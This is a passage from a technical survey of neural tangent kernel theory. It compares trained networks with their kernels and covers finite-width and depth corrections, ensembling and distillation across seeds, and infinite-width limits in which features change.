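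Large learning rates explain only part of the network's advantage on the artificial task. The network still did better than both kernels at the lowest rates, though it did better again at higher ones. Vyas and colleagues could not determine whether the same is true for photographs, because they lacked the compute to train at rates low enough for the error to stop changing, or to repeat the exponent measurement at other widths.

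They also tested a modest correction to the kernel, keeping the second-order term in the expansion around the initial weights, but it did not reproduce the network's exponent.

### The kernel of a trained network

Vyas and colleagues trained a network on n images, computed its empirical tangent kernel at the end of training instead of the beginning, and used that kernel for an ordinary kernel fit to n images, starting from zero. This fit had nearly the same error as the network, so the change in the kernel during training accounts for most of the gap between the network and its initial kernel.

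In one experiment, kernels were taken from networks trained on between 500 and 1,024,000 images, and each was fitted to only 500 images. Across the whole range, error fell as the network's training set grew. When the kernel was held fixed and the number of images used for the fit varied, kernels from networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 images had learning-curve exponents of 0.103 and 0.097, worse than the kernel at initialisation. Such a kernel already contains much of what its network learned from the labels, so its error starts low and further examples add little. The network's curve is steeper because additional examples also improve its features. In this set-up, no kernel frozen at a fixed amount of training reproduced the network's exponent.

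Researchers disagree about when during training the kernel changes. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-20, another convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs (passes through the data). At various points they replaced the network with its linearisation and trained that instead. Switching after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error of switching at the start. Switching after 30 to 90 epochs matched the fully trained network.

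Fort and colleagues described a brief chaotic phase of training followed by a stable one. In the first two or three epochs, the kernel changed fast. Two copies of the network made during this phase and trained on different random batches ended in separate regions of low loss. Later, the kernel changed at a slow, constant speed, and copies made then ended in the same region.

Vyas and colleagues found no such transition in the kernel's performance when they plotted error against training time with both axes logarithmic. The network behaved like its initial kernel for about 140 batches, roughly half an epoch. After that, the kernel's error fell along a nearly straight line until the training error dropped below 5 per cent, where their measurements ended. The two sets of measurements are compatible. An error that falls as t^(−0.3) shrinks by a third between the first and fourth epochs and by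 about 3 per cent between the 30th and the 33rd. On ordinary axes, this looks like a sudden drop followed by a plateau. The straight line doesn't rule out the separate finding about copies of the network, which Vyas and colleagues did not test.

A network linearised late in training starts from the trained network's predictions, so it would be accurate even if its kernel were poor. The kernel fits that Vyas and colleagues used are a stricter test of the kernel because they have to recover those predictions from the data.

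### Fully connected networks against convolutional ones

Vyas and colleagues claimed only that realistic settings exist in which networks scale better, and they chose convolutional networks for both of their image tasks. With other architectures the kernel can come out ahead. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, compared three architectures on CIFAR-10:

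- a fully connected network with three layers of width 2,048;
- a convolutional network with eight layers of 512 channels, whose output layer reads every image position separately;
- the same convolutional network with pooling, which averages over all positions before the output, so that shifting the image hardly changes the result.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent. All results use the kernel parameterisation and no altered copies of the images. Plain training uses small learning rates and no regularisation. Tuned training uses a larger learning rate, a penalty on large weights and early stopping.

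| Architecture | Plain network | Infinite tangent kernel | Average of 64 plain networks | Tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 55.4 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 60.7 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 77.5 |
| Convolutional, pooling | 80.6 | 77.0 | 85.2 | 82.4 |

These scores are old and low for CIFAR-10, but comparing the rows is still informative. The fully connected kernel did better than any individual fully connected network, tuned or not. Averaging many networks closed the gap, so most of the gap came from variation between initialisations, which the kernel's prediction does not have.

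The unpooled convolutional network overtook its kernel only after tuning. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position. At infinite width, this sharing doesn't affect an unpooled network's predictions, so the kernel cannot benefit from it. Lee and colleagues shifted the test images to see whether finite networks benefit. As the shift grew, a wide unpooled network lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one, but a narrower one trained with a weight penalty lost it much more slowly. They argue that a network can benefit from shared filters only when it is far from the kernel regime.

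Pooling makes both the network and its kernel more tolerant of shifts, and the pooled network slightly outperformed the pooled kernel even with plain training. Evening out the variances of the pixel patterns raised the pooled kernel's accuracy to 83.2 per cent, within a point or two of a network given the same treatment. Some of the apparent gap between a network and its kernel therefore reflects how much effort has gone into preparing the data for each.

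Lee and colleagues also found that the covariance kernel, which corresponds to training only the output layer, usually did slightly better than the tangent kernel. Letting every weight move a little, as the tangent kernel assumes, does not seem to have helped on these images.

### Tasks on which learned features hurt

Variation between initialisations only partly explains why fully connected networks do worse than their kernels. In *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (2022), Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues averaged over initialisations and still found that feature learning hurt. The infinite tangent kernel had a lower test error than very wide fully connected networks trained in the feature-learning regime on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10.

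Their explanation begins with a network of one hidden layer. If its initial weights are very small, or if training penalises large weights, its neurons end up pointing in a limited number of directions, at most about as many as there are training examples. Each ReLU neuron puts a sharp bend in the output along its own direction. The kernel's prediction draws on neurons in all directions and is smoother. When the label depends on a single direction, as in the examples where kernels need far too much data, the concentration of neurons makes the network efficient. When the target varies smoothly in every direction, the bends add error to the network's prediction.

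Petrini and colleagues worked out the scaling exponents for random targets on a sphere in d dimensions, with a number ν that is larger for smoother targets:

kernel: β = min(2(d − 1) + 2, 2ν) / (d − 1)
feature learning: β = min((d − 1) + 3, 2ν) / (d − 1)

For rough targets, 2ν is the smallest term in both lines, so the exponents are equal. For a very smooth target in five dimensions, the exponent is 2.5 for the kernel and 1.75 for the network, so ten times as much data divides the kernel's squared error by about 316 and the network's by about 56. The argument is partly heuristic above two dimensions, but simulations with a constant target in two, three and five dimensions agreed with it, except for some runs that had not trained long enough.

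They proposed that the smooth directions in photographs are small deformations, such as a slight stretching of the picture, which leave the class unchanged. They measured how much a model's output changed when a deformation moved each pixel by about one position, relative to the change caused by random noise of the same size. By this measure, the kernel was less sensitive than the network at every training set size on all three data sets.

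This explanation does not fit convolutional networks well. Petrini and colleagues point out that many of the best architectures are not stable under deformations at initialisation but become more stable as they learn features. They have no explanation for this change, so theorems about fully connected networks may be a poor guide to why feature learning helps in modern networks.

In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) kept the CIFAR-10 images but replaced the labels. They computed the eigenfunctions of each network's tangent kernel at initialisation and used the sign of one eigenfunction as the label. They trained a plain network, a small convolutional network (LeNet) and a ResNet-18 on these tasks, along with their linearisations. The linearised models predicted these labels much better than the networks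 did.

The tasks favour the kernel by construction, so the result shows only that feature learning is not always an advantage. But the same tasks were hard for the networks and their linearisations, with test accuracy falling as the eigenvalue fell. On the harder tasks, the networks also took longer to train and their weights moved further.

The kernel also predicted difficulty on tasks where the networks did better than their linearisations. Each input was labelled by which side of a plane through image space it fell on, and the kernel predicted which planes would be easy for a convolutional network to learn. The tangent kernel at initialisation can therefore rank tasks by difficulty for a network even when its prediction of the error is far off.

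Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues traced the harm to the kernel's movement. During training, the kernel changes mainly by giving more weight to the function the network is being trained to fit. They trained a ResNet-18 on the 400th eigenfunction and compared linearised models using its initial and final kernels. The final kernel fitted the training labels much faster, but its test accuracy was much lower, about the same as the network's. The kernel had adapted to the training examples within a few iterations. With ordinary labels, separating five classes of CIFAR-10 from the other five, the same movement considerably improved some networks' accuracy.

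On those ordinary labels, the networks outperformed their kernels mostly when the training sets were larger. With few examples, the networks could fit the data without moving far from their initial weights, where linearisation is accurate. This agrees with the crossing curves that Vyas and colleagues later found.

### Kernels on millions of examples

Tangent kernels were long impractical for large training sets because the table of similarities between examples grows with the square of the number of examples. In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) spread the work over many machines and reached five million examples, with a similarity table of about 100 terabytes. Even for CIFAR-10, computing the kernel of a Myrtle network takes around 300 GPU hours, compared with less than a minute for a Gaussian kernel.

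Adlam and colleagues tested three kernels on CIFAR-5m and found that the test loss of each fell as a power of the number of examples, over four to five orders of magnitude. The exponent was larger for convolutional kernels than for fully connected ones, and largest with pooling. So power-law learning curves do not by themselves indicate feature learning, and the architecture affects the exponent even when the features are fixed. Adlam and colleagues measured these curves only for kernels, and their comparisons with networks use single accuracies rather than learning curves.

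They also tested data augmentation, the standard practice of adding flipped, cropped or recoloured copies of the training images. With 20 times as many CIFAR-10 images, the Myrtle kernel reached 91.2 per cent, then a record for a pure kernel method. A Myrtle network trained with augmentation had reached 96.0 per cent, so the kernel made more than twice as many errors. The fully connected kernel also lost its lead under augmentation, scoring 64.1 per cent compared with 69.4 for a well-tuned fully connected network.

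Results on other data were closer:

- On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes, the kernel reached 44.7 per cent. Without augmentation, two networks had scored 43.1 and 45.4 per cent.
- In predicting how mutations affect a viral protein used in gene therapy, it beat the best earlier result on three of six test splits (with a rank correlation of 0.84 against 0.75 on one of them) and fell slightly short on the others.
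- In predicting the biological activity of small molecules, its average precision was 0.265, compared with 0.202 and 0.227 for two comparable graph networks and 0.301 for the best model at the time.

All of these data sets are small compared with those used to train large models. At the usual ImageNet resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, each similarity between two images takes 2,401 times as much computation as it does for CIFAR-10, so the same comparison is hard to run on ImageNet.

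### Practical widths and large models

Another way to test whether the kernel account applies to a network is to check the conditions of its theorems. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) did this in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* for a theorem guaranteeing that a faster variant of gradient descent converges quickly in the kernel regime. The theorem requires the kernel's smallest eigenvalue to be positive, which held in their fully connected networks from a width of about 500. It also requires the network's slopes to stay nearly constant within the distance the weights might move.

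This stability condition failed in every experiment. With 16 training examples of two numbers each, a network with one hidden layer still violated it at a width of ten million. According to the theory, the instability shrinks only as the width to the power −1/6, so halving it takes 64 times as many neurons. For a ten-layer convolutional network trained on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the measured value was many orders of magnitude too large, and it got worse with more images.

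The condition is sufficient but not necessary for fast convergence, and Wenger and colleagues checked it at random points around the initial weights, which training might never reach. Their result undermines the guarantee for practical networks but doesn't measure how far those networks are from their kernels. They restrict their conclusion to architectures in current use with Jacot's parameterisation.

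Convergence proofs also call for caution, because the widths they give are sufficient but can be vastly more than a network needs. According to *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2026), the standard condition for a network with one trained hidden layer requires 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ neurons even for small examples. Yet Simon, Dickens and colleagues found that kernel equations predicted the test error of real networks a few hundred neurons wide.

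There is less evidence for the architectures behind current models. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the empirical tangent kernel of a vision transformer, which processes images, through 800 epochs. The kernel changed sharply in the first 50 epochs and looked constant from about epoch 200, but by then it had already moved away from the kernel that the infinite-width theory uses. The measurement used only ten training images. A plot against ordinary epochs can also hide slow improvement, as the disagreement over Fort's transition showed.

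For language models, the best evidence of kernel-like behaviour comes from fine-tuning. Simon and colleagues (2026) cite recent work in which fine-tuning stays close to linear, although they call linearised networks unrealistic in other respects. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values. This keeps the tangent kernel nearly constant, and the paper bounds the distance between the fine-tuned model and its linearisation. The kernel comes from the pretrained network, so pretraining has already shaped its features. It is therefore closer to the trained kernels of Vyas and colleagues than to the kernel at initialisation, and its success in fine-tuning is not evidence that a fixed kernel could replace pretraining.

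## Randomness at initialisation and what width does to it

Lee and colleagues averaged the outputs of 64 plain fully connected networks that differed only in their random initial weights. The average performed nearly as well as the infinite kernel, although each network alone had done much worse. At infinite width the tangent kernel is the same for every initialisation, so the kernel account leaves out this variation between networks, as well as changes in the features.

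### What stays random at infinite width

At initialisation, a network computes a random function f₀ and has a random tangent kernel, which governs how it learns. Width affects the function and the kernel differently.

The same network has one hidden layer of N ReLU neurons and an output divided by √N. For an input x of length 1, its initial output f₀(x) has variance 0.5 at every width. The kernel value K(x, x) is an average over the neurons. Inactive neurons contribute zero, and active ones contribute z² + a², where z is the neuron's total input and a is its output weight. These contributions have mean 1 and variance 3, so K(x, x) typically differs from its infinite-width limit of 1 by about √(3/N).

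| Width N | Typical size of the initial output | Typical error in K(x, x) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.71 | 0.0017 |

The predictions of two infinitely wide networks therefore differ only through what remains of f₀ after training. Subtracting f₀ removes that difference but does not reduce the randomness of a finite network's kernel. That randomness shrinks only with more neurons or with averaging over several networks.

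The initial output f₀ also shrinks to zero as the network widens if the output multiplier is 1/N instead of 1/√N. Simon and colleagues note that this happens in the infinite-width limit in which features change.

### How depth multiplies the randomness

With several layers, the random errors multiply. Suppose each layer has n ReLU neurons and each weight has variance 2/n, the usual choice for such networks. Each layer then multiplies the squared length of the signal by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n, so the squared length stays constant on average but varies between networks. The variance is this large because half the neurons output zero and the squares of the others vary a lot.

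At width 100, one layer changes the squared length by about 22 per cent in either direction. After 100 layers, the squared length still has a mean of 1, but the mean of its square is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130. In most such networks the signal ends up much weaker than the average, and in a few it ends up far stronger.

The tangent kernel of a deep network is a sum over layers. Each term multiplies the squared length of the signal that reaches the layer by the squared length of the gradient that comes back from the output, so the kernel inherits these products of random factors. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that for ReLU networks the mean of K(x, x) does not depend on the width at all. The mean of its square, divided by the square of its mean, is proportional to

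exp(5β), β = 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …

up to constant factors, where n₁, n₂ and so on are the layer widths. The relative variance is this ratio minus 1. Because β adds up reciprocals, one narrow layer can dominate it. Nine layers of width 1,000 and one of width 10 give β = 0.109, about the same as ten layers of width 92.

Constant factors matter when the ratio is close to 1. *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (Seleznova and Kutyniok, 2022) gives the exact ratio in the limit where depth and width grow together. Its formulas give these approximate values for networks of width 1,000 with 1,000 input numbers.

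| Depth | Weight variance 2/n | Weight variance above 2/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 1.26 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 56 |

With the usual weights, the kernel's standard deviation is about 15 per cent of its mean at depth 10, half its mean at depth 100, and nearly five times its mean at depth 1,000. Seleznova and Kutyniok checked the formulas against 500 initialisations each of networks of width 100, 200 and 500, and found good agreement.

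If the weight variance is below 2/n, the ratio tends to 1 however deep the network is. Signals and gradients then shrink at every layer, so the layers nearest the output contribute nearly all of the kernel. With a variance of 1/n, the last ten layers account for about 99.9 per cent of it, and the random factors accumulated in earlier layers have little effect. Physicists call the case below 2/n the ordered phase and the case above it the chaotic phase. The usual choice, 2/n, is the border between them, known as the edge of chaos.

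The same boundary determines whether the kernel changes. Seleznova and Kutyniok calculated the average relative change in K(x, x) after one gradient step on the single example x. In the joint limit, this change goes to zero in the ordered phase and to infinity in the chaotic phase. They conclude that a network that is deep relative to its width can behave as kernel theory describes only in the ordered phase.

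In the ordered phase, K(x, z) for two different inputs quickly approaches K(x, x) as layers are added, so the kernel barely distinguishes between inputs and provides little basis for prediction. The kernel can also change during training even if it barely changes in the first step. When Seleznova and Kutyniok trained networks with 20 layers of width 300 on handwritten digits, the kernel developed larger values for pairs of digits from the same class, and it changed noticeably even in the ordered phase.

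### Fluctuations and feature learning at the same order

At the edge of chaos, the kernel's movement depends on depth and width in much the same way as its randomness. Hanin and Nica proved that the relative change in the first step, per unit of learning rate, is on average

L²/(n·n₀) × exp(5L/n)

up to constant factors, where L is the depth, n the width and n₀ the number of inputs. With n and n₀ both 1,000, this is about 0.0001 at depth 10 and about 150 at depth 1,000. A network whose kernel varies strongly between initialisations is thus also one whose kernel can change substantially during training.

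Hanin and Nica conjectured a regime of "weak feature learning", in which depth and width are both large and their ratio is small but not zero. In this regime, the network would be stable enough to train and its kernel could still adapt to the data. Their theorem shows that the kernel changes, but not that the change is useful.

Roberts and Yaida (2021) turned the idea into a general method in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book based on research with Hanin. Using an approach that physicists apply to weakly interacting particles, they write the distribution of trained networks as the infinite-width result plus corrections proportional to 1/n, 1/n², and so on, and they calculate the first correction.

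At infinite width, only the initial output and its first derivatives with respect to the parameters matter. For a network of width n, the 1/n correction also depends on the second and third derivatives, which describe how the first derivatives change as the parameters move. Including them makes the initial distribution slightly non-Gaussian, makes the result depend on the learning algorithm, and lets the hidden features respond to the data. On this view, the kernel account omits feature learning and random variation between networks because both vanish at infinite width and return only with the first correction.

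Roberts and Yaida found that the finite-width corrections form a series in the depth-to-width ratio L/n. When the ratio is close to zero, the infinite-width theory describes the network fairly well, but in their terms the network is not really deep. When the ratio is small but not negligible, adding the first correction should give an accurate description. When it is large, networks vary so much from one initialisation to the next that no simple description exists. They estimate an optimal ratio between these extremes and show that residual connections raise it, which makes deeper networks easier to train and describe.

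Roberts and Yaida argue that most practical networks have a small enough ratio for the first correction to predict them well. Their book includes no experiments to support this because, they say, readers can easily run the checks, and they report having done so privately. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025) published a test of part of their claim in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*. They calculated all the first-order corrections to the kernel's statistics for arbitrary inputs, and the results matched randomly sampled networks at widths of about 20 or more. This is good evidence that the expansion describes the kernel's randomness, but predicting a network's test error after long training is a harder test.

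### Averaging networks trained from different seeds

A random seed is the number from which a computer generates its random choices, including a network's initial weights. Engineers have long known that an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks trained from different seeds, improves accuracy. If seeds only added noise to a fixed kernel, averaging should help kernel models in the same way.

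Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*. They trained ten models with the same architecture, data and settings but different seeds. They then compared a single model, the average of the ten models' outputs, the sum of ten such models trained as one from the start, and a single new model trained to reproduce the averaged outputs, which is called knowledge distillation.

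They did this for ordinary convolutional networks and for linear models built on the tangent-kernel features of finite networks at initialisation. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The single score is the mean of ten for the network and the best of ten for the kernel.

| Model and data | Single | Average of ten | Sum trained together | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network (ResNet-28-2), CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 96.3 | 95.0 | 96.2 |
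| Network (ResNet-28-2), CIFAR-100 | 76.4 | 81.1 | 73.2 | 79.0 |
| Kernel (ResNet-10-4), CIFAR-10 | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.9 | 66.0 |
| Kernel (ResNet-10-4), CIFAR-100 | 31.9 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 31.4 |

Averaging helps both kernel models and neural networks, but joint training and distillation affect them differently. Each kernel model has its own set of random features. Averaging ten models combines their ten sets, and training the sum works even better because it fits all the features jointly. Distilling the average into a single kernel model fails because that model lacks the features of the other nine.

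With networks, training the sum of the members was worse than training one member alone, so the ensemble's advantage cannot come from having more features available. Distilling the ensemble into a single network of the original size kept more than half of its gain on CIFAR-100. A network of that size could therefore represent a better function than the one ordinary training on the labels had found.

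Allen-Zhu and Li explain this by supposing that images contain several clues, or "views", each enough to identify their class. One can recognise a car by its wheels, headlights or windows. Their simplest example has two classes with two features each. Both features of the correct class appear in 80 per cent of images, only the first in 10 per cent, and only the second in 10 per cent. Every image also contains a faint trace of one feature from the other class.

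Gradient descent then proceeds as follows:

- Depending on its initial weights, the network picks up one of the two features for each class. That feature is enough to classify 90 per cent of the training images.
- Once the network classifies an image correctly by a wide margin, the image contributes almost nothing to the gradient.
- The remaining 10 per cent are too few to teach the network the missing feature, so it memorises them from accidental details.

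The network reaches 100 per cent on its training images and 90 per cent on new ones. A network trained from another seed reaches the same accuracy but may rely on the other feature. In an ensemble of ten, the chance that all the networks learned the same feature for a given class is about 1 in 500, so their average almost always uses both features.

This also explains why distillation works. Because of the faint trace, the ensemble gives an image of the first class a small score for the second class. A network trained to match that score has to learn the feature behind the trace, even if it already classifies the image correctly. The ordinary label names only the correct class, so training on it doesn't require the network to learn that feature.

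Allen-Zhu and Li proved a version of this for two-layer convolutional networks and many classes. If a fraction μ of the images show only one view, a single network has an error of about μ/2, while an ensemble, or a network distilled from it, has an error of at most 0.01μ. A network trained to match just one other network has an error of at most 0.26μ, since it combines its own features with its teacher's. Consistent with this, matching one other network raised the accuracy of ResNet-28-2 on CIFAR-100 from 76.4 to 78.1 per cent.

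The theorem concerns artificial data designed to have several views, so its relevance depends on whether photographs have them too. To test this, Allen-Zhu and Li took the output of an intermediate layer in a trained network and trained new networks on only an eighth of its channels. In one case, a single network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 76.1 to 69.2 per cent, but an ensemble's fell only from 79.6 to 78.2. Different channels evidently carry overlapping information about the class, and the ensemble recovers most of what any one network misses. On artificial data with Gaussian inputs and no such views, ensembles gave no consistent gain.

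Allen-Zhu and Li also argue that reduced variance does not explain the gain. Their ten networks had almost identical accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-100, so the ensemble was not compensating for a few bad runs. This argument is incomplete, because networks with equal accuracy can still make mistakes on different images, and other researchers call that disagreement variance.

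### Noise that width removes

The opposing view is that differences between seeds are mostly an imperfection of finite networks, and that widening a network removes them. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, measured when these differences start to matter. For each setting, they trained 400 ReLU networks to fit polynomials on a sphere, one for each pairing of 20 training sets with 20 initialisations. They subtracted each network's initial output, so that initialisation added randomness only through the kernel and features.

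In the kernel regime, a finite network always had higher test error than its infinite-width kernel, but the average of 20 networks came close to the kernel's performance. The test error of a single network in this regime is the kernel's error plus a term proportional to 1/N, where N is the width. More training data reduces the kernel's error but does not remove the added term, so the network's learning curve flattens out.

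For these targets, the kernel's error falls as 1/P², where P is the number of training examples. The two terms are equal when 1/P² is about 1/N, so P is about √N. Atanasov and colleagues found this scaling in their experiments. Up to a constant, finite width therefore starts to limit a network of width 1,000 at around 30 examples, and making the network a hundred times wider raises that number only to around 300.

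Finite width matters much later when learning is slow. If the infinite network's error falls as P^(−β), where P is the number of training examples, the crossover for a network of width N comes at about N^(1/β) examples. For β = ½, a network of width 1,000 reaches it at about a million. No single ratio of data to width therefore marks the point where the infinite-width theory fails. Ariosto (2024), in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*, develops a theory for training sets that grow in proportion to width, where the Gaussian-process description is hard to apply, and obtains a closed formula for the test error of a network with one hidden layer. On smooth targets like the polynomials, the infinite-width theory can start to fail with far fewer examples than that.

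Feature learning delays the crossover to larger training sets. Atanasov and colleagues strengthened feature learning in their networks by reducing the output scale. These networks beat the infinite-width kernel over an intermediate range of training-set sizes, but with enough data they too fell behind it. Averaging also helped them less. When the kernel changes to favour the target, the signal grows relative to the random part, so the seed affects the result less.

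They also found that, in the lazy regime, averaging the kernels of many networks and then doing one regression worked better than averaging the networks' predictions, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's result from training kernel models as a sum. The difference was negligible for networks that learned features strongly.

Polynomials on a sphere are a simple test. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, turned to photographs and text. They used a parameterisation in which features keep changing however wide the network is, and mostly trained on fresh data without repeating any. They looked for the width beyond which further widening made almost no difference:

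- about 128 channels for a full pass through the five million images of CIFAR-5m;
- about 512 for four passes through ImageNet;
- about 4,000 for a transformer's single pass through WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

These widths are all within the range that engineers use; GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has a width of 12,288. Beyond them, the networks' losses converged, and so did their outputs on individual test examples, their feature kernels and the transformers' attention patterns. This does not hold in Jacot's parameterisation, where widening a network moves it towards the kernel regime and so changes what it learns.

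On the harder tasks, the agreement held early in training and then broke down, starting with the narrowest networks. Differences between seeds explain only part of this. The variance between seeds fell in proportion to 1/width, and ensembling removed it, but an ensemble of narrow networks still did worse than one wide network. Vyas and colleagues call this remaining gap the bias of narrower width, and on hard tasks it was much larger than the variance.

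They traced it to the eigenfunctions of the tangent kernel. When they averaged kernels over many initialisations, the eigenvalues were almost the same at every width, but in narrow networks more of the target function lay in eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues, which take longer to learn. The pattern appeared both in lazy networks fitting a polynomial and in the final kernels of networks trained on CIFAR-5m.

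Vyas and colleagues found that late in training on ImageNet and WikiText-103, the loss approached its wide-network value as a power of the width. The power differed between tasks and was clearly not −1, the value a leading 1/n correction would give. This bears on the method of Roberts and Yaida, although they expand around the kernel limit and Vyas and colleagues were considering expansions around the feature-learning limit. A theory that keeps only the first correction is likely to have trouble with long training on hard tasks.

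The results on ensembles seem to conflict, since Allen-Zhu and Li found that averaging networks trained from different seeds gives a gain that a larger model does not. But their larger model was a sum of separate networks, which differs from one wide network because neurons in different members are not connected. They also report that a single ResNet-28-10, which has five times as many channels as ResNet-28-2, scored 81.5 per cent on CIFAR-100, slightly above the 81.1 per cent from averaging ten ResNet-28-2 networks. The wide network has about 2.5 times as many weights as that ensemble. Averaging ten networks added 4.8 points at the narrow width but only 3.2 at the wide one.

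The amount of data may explain much of the rest. In the multi-view account, a network does not learn the second feature because it has already fitted nearly all its examples. With a constant supply of fresh images, new one-view examples would keep producing gradients until the network learned the missing feature. Vyas and colleagues trained mostly on fresh images, whereas CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, which the networks see many times. When Vyas and colleagues reused data and replaced half the labels with wrong ones, the seeds mattered much more, and some ensembles of narrow networks beat ensembles of wide ones.

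### The Discretization Hypothesis

Many theorists suspect that the infinite network is the real object of study and that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to it. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. They compare using a finite network to solving a differential equation on a computer, where a grid replaces continuous space and time. A finer grid takes more computation and brings the answer closer to the true solution. Width and depth would determine how fine the grid is, and the learning rate, batch size and amount of data might do so too.

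If the hypothesis is right, finite size typically makes a network worse and is useful only because it saves data, time, memory and compute. Simon and colleagues concede that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it, though much of the theory of large models makes little sense without it. They write that falsifying it would require showing that finite size brings a general benefit that nothing else can provide.

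The convolutional networks that beat their infinite kernels on dogs and horses, and got worse when made very wide, are not a counterexample, because feature learning doesn't require finite width. In the kernel limit it appears only as a correction in 1/n, but other scalings keep the features changing at infinite width. The narrow ensembles that won on wrongly labelled images are a better candidate, though one data set with half its labels wrong doesn't establish a general benefit.

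The gain from averaging the outputs of networks trained from different seeds is harder to judge against the hypothesis, which implies that it should disappear as networks widen. On CIFAR-100 it was still about three points at the largest width Allen-Zhu and Li tried. Distillation can give a single network much of the gain, but it requires first training the ten finite networks that disagree. A precise version of the hypothesis would have to specify whether this counts as providing the benefit another way.

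## Infinite-width limits in which features change

Dividing the output of a one-hidden-layer network by √N freezes its features as the width N grows. Dividing by N instead keeps them moving at any width:

f(x) = (1/N) Σⱼ aⱼhⱼ(x)

Suppose again that training has to raise the output by 1 and that the features have a typical size of 1. Each neuron's contribution is now divided by N, so the N changes add up to 1 only if each output weight moves by about 1. With the 1/√N scaling, each weight had to move by only 0.01 at width 10,000. The output weights start at about 1, so they now move as far as their initial size, and the hidden weights do the same. The learning rate has to be N times larger to do this in the same number of steps, because the slope of the output with respect to each weight is only 1/N.

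### Neurons as a moving distribution

As in Sernau's argument, a distribution ρ over possible neurons describes an infinitely wide layer, and training moves this distribution. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, started from the squared error averaged over all inputs:

error = average of y² + (2/N) Σᵢ V(θᵢ) + (1/N²) Σᵢⱼ U(θᵢ, θⱼ)

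Here θᵢ stands for all the weights of neuron i. V is minus the average product of the neuron's output and the label, and U is the average product of two neurons' outputs. Gradient descent pushes each neuron towards weights that make its output agree with the labels, and away from weights that duplicate what other neurons already compute. In the limit of many neurons and small steps, each neuron moves downhill on

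Ψ(θ) = V(θ) + average of U(θ, θ′) over all neurons θ′

and this landscape changes as the neurons move. Physicists use equations of the same kind for a gas of particles, and they call the approach mean-field because each particle responds only to the average effect of the others.

Mei and colleagues proved that stochastic gradient descent follows this equation if each example appears only once, the width is much larger than D (the number of parameters per neuron), and the step size is much smaller than 1/D. For images of 784 pixels, D is about 786. The required width does not depend on the number of training examples. The team tested the equation on a network of 800 neurons, using inputs of 40 numbers drawn from two Gaussian distributions with the same mean and different spreads. The distribution of the weight vectors' lengths closely matched the prediction throughout training.

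The loss is a convex function of ρ, so it has no bad local minima in ρ. Training can still get stuck, because neurons move continuously and cannot jump between regions. *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) gives conditions that prevent this. If the initial neurons cover every direction, some of them always lie in a direction that would reduce the loss. With ReLU neurons, for example, the contribution of those neurons can then grow until the loss falls. Chizat and Bach proved that, under these conditions, if training converges in the many-neuron limit, it reaches the lowest possible loss. The theorem doesn't guarantee convergence or give its speed. In their experiments, moderate numbers of neurons were enough, and moving the neurons worked far better than reweighting a very large fixed set of them.

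The tangent-kernel equation also holds in this limit, but its kernel changes during training. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, derived a version whose kernel depends on the current distribution of neurons. At any fixed time, a network of width N differs from the limit by about 1/√N. They found conditions under which long training reduces the difference between the network and its target to about 1/N. With random batches, this requires the batch size to grow as N². Their derivations are formal arguments rather than rigorous proofs, but experiments with up to 25 input dimensions agreed with the 1/N scaling.

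### Which scalings let a deep network learn features

These results cover one wide layer. A deep network needs an initial scale and a learning rate for every layer. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classified the choices that are powers of the width n. In their scheme, each layer's weights carry a multiplier n^(−a) and start with standard deviation n^(−b), where a and b can differ between layers, and the learning rate is proportional to n^(−c).

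Some choices are unstable, meaning that the features or outputs grow without limit as the network widens. Others are trivial, meaning that the output never changes. For all the rest, Yang and Hu calculated a single exponent r, such that training changes the last layer's features by an amount of order n^(−r). They proved that there are only two possibilities:

- If r = 0, the features change at infinite width.
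- If r is positive, the infinite-width network trains exactly like a kernel method with a fixed kernel.

Jacot's parameterisation has r = ½, as does the standard parameterisation in software libraries when the learning rate shrinks as 1/n to keep the output from diverging. The 1/N scaling for one hidden layer has r = 0.

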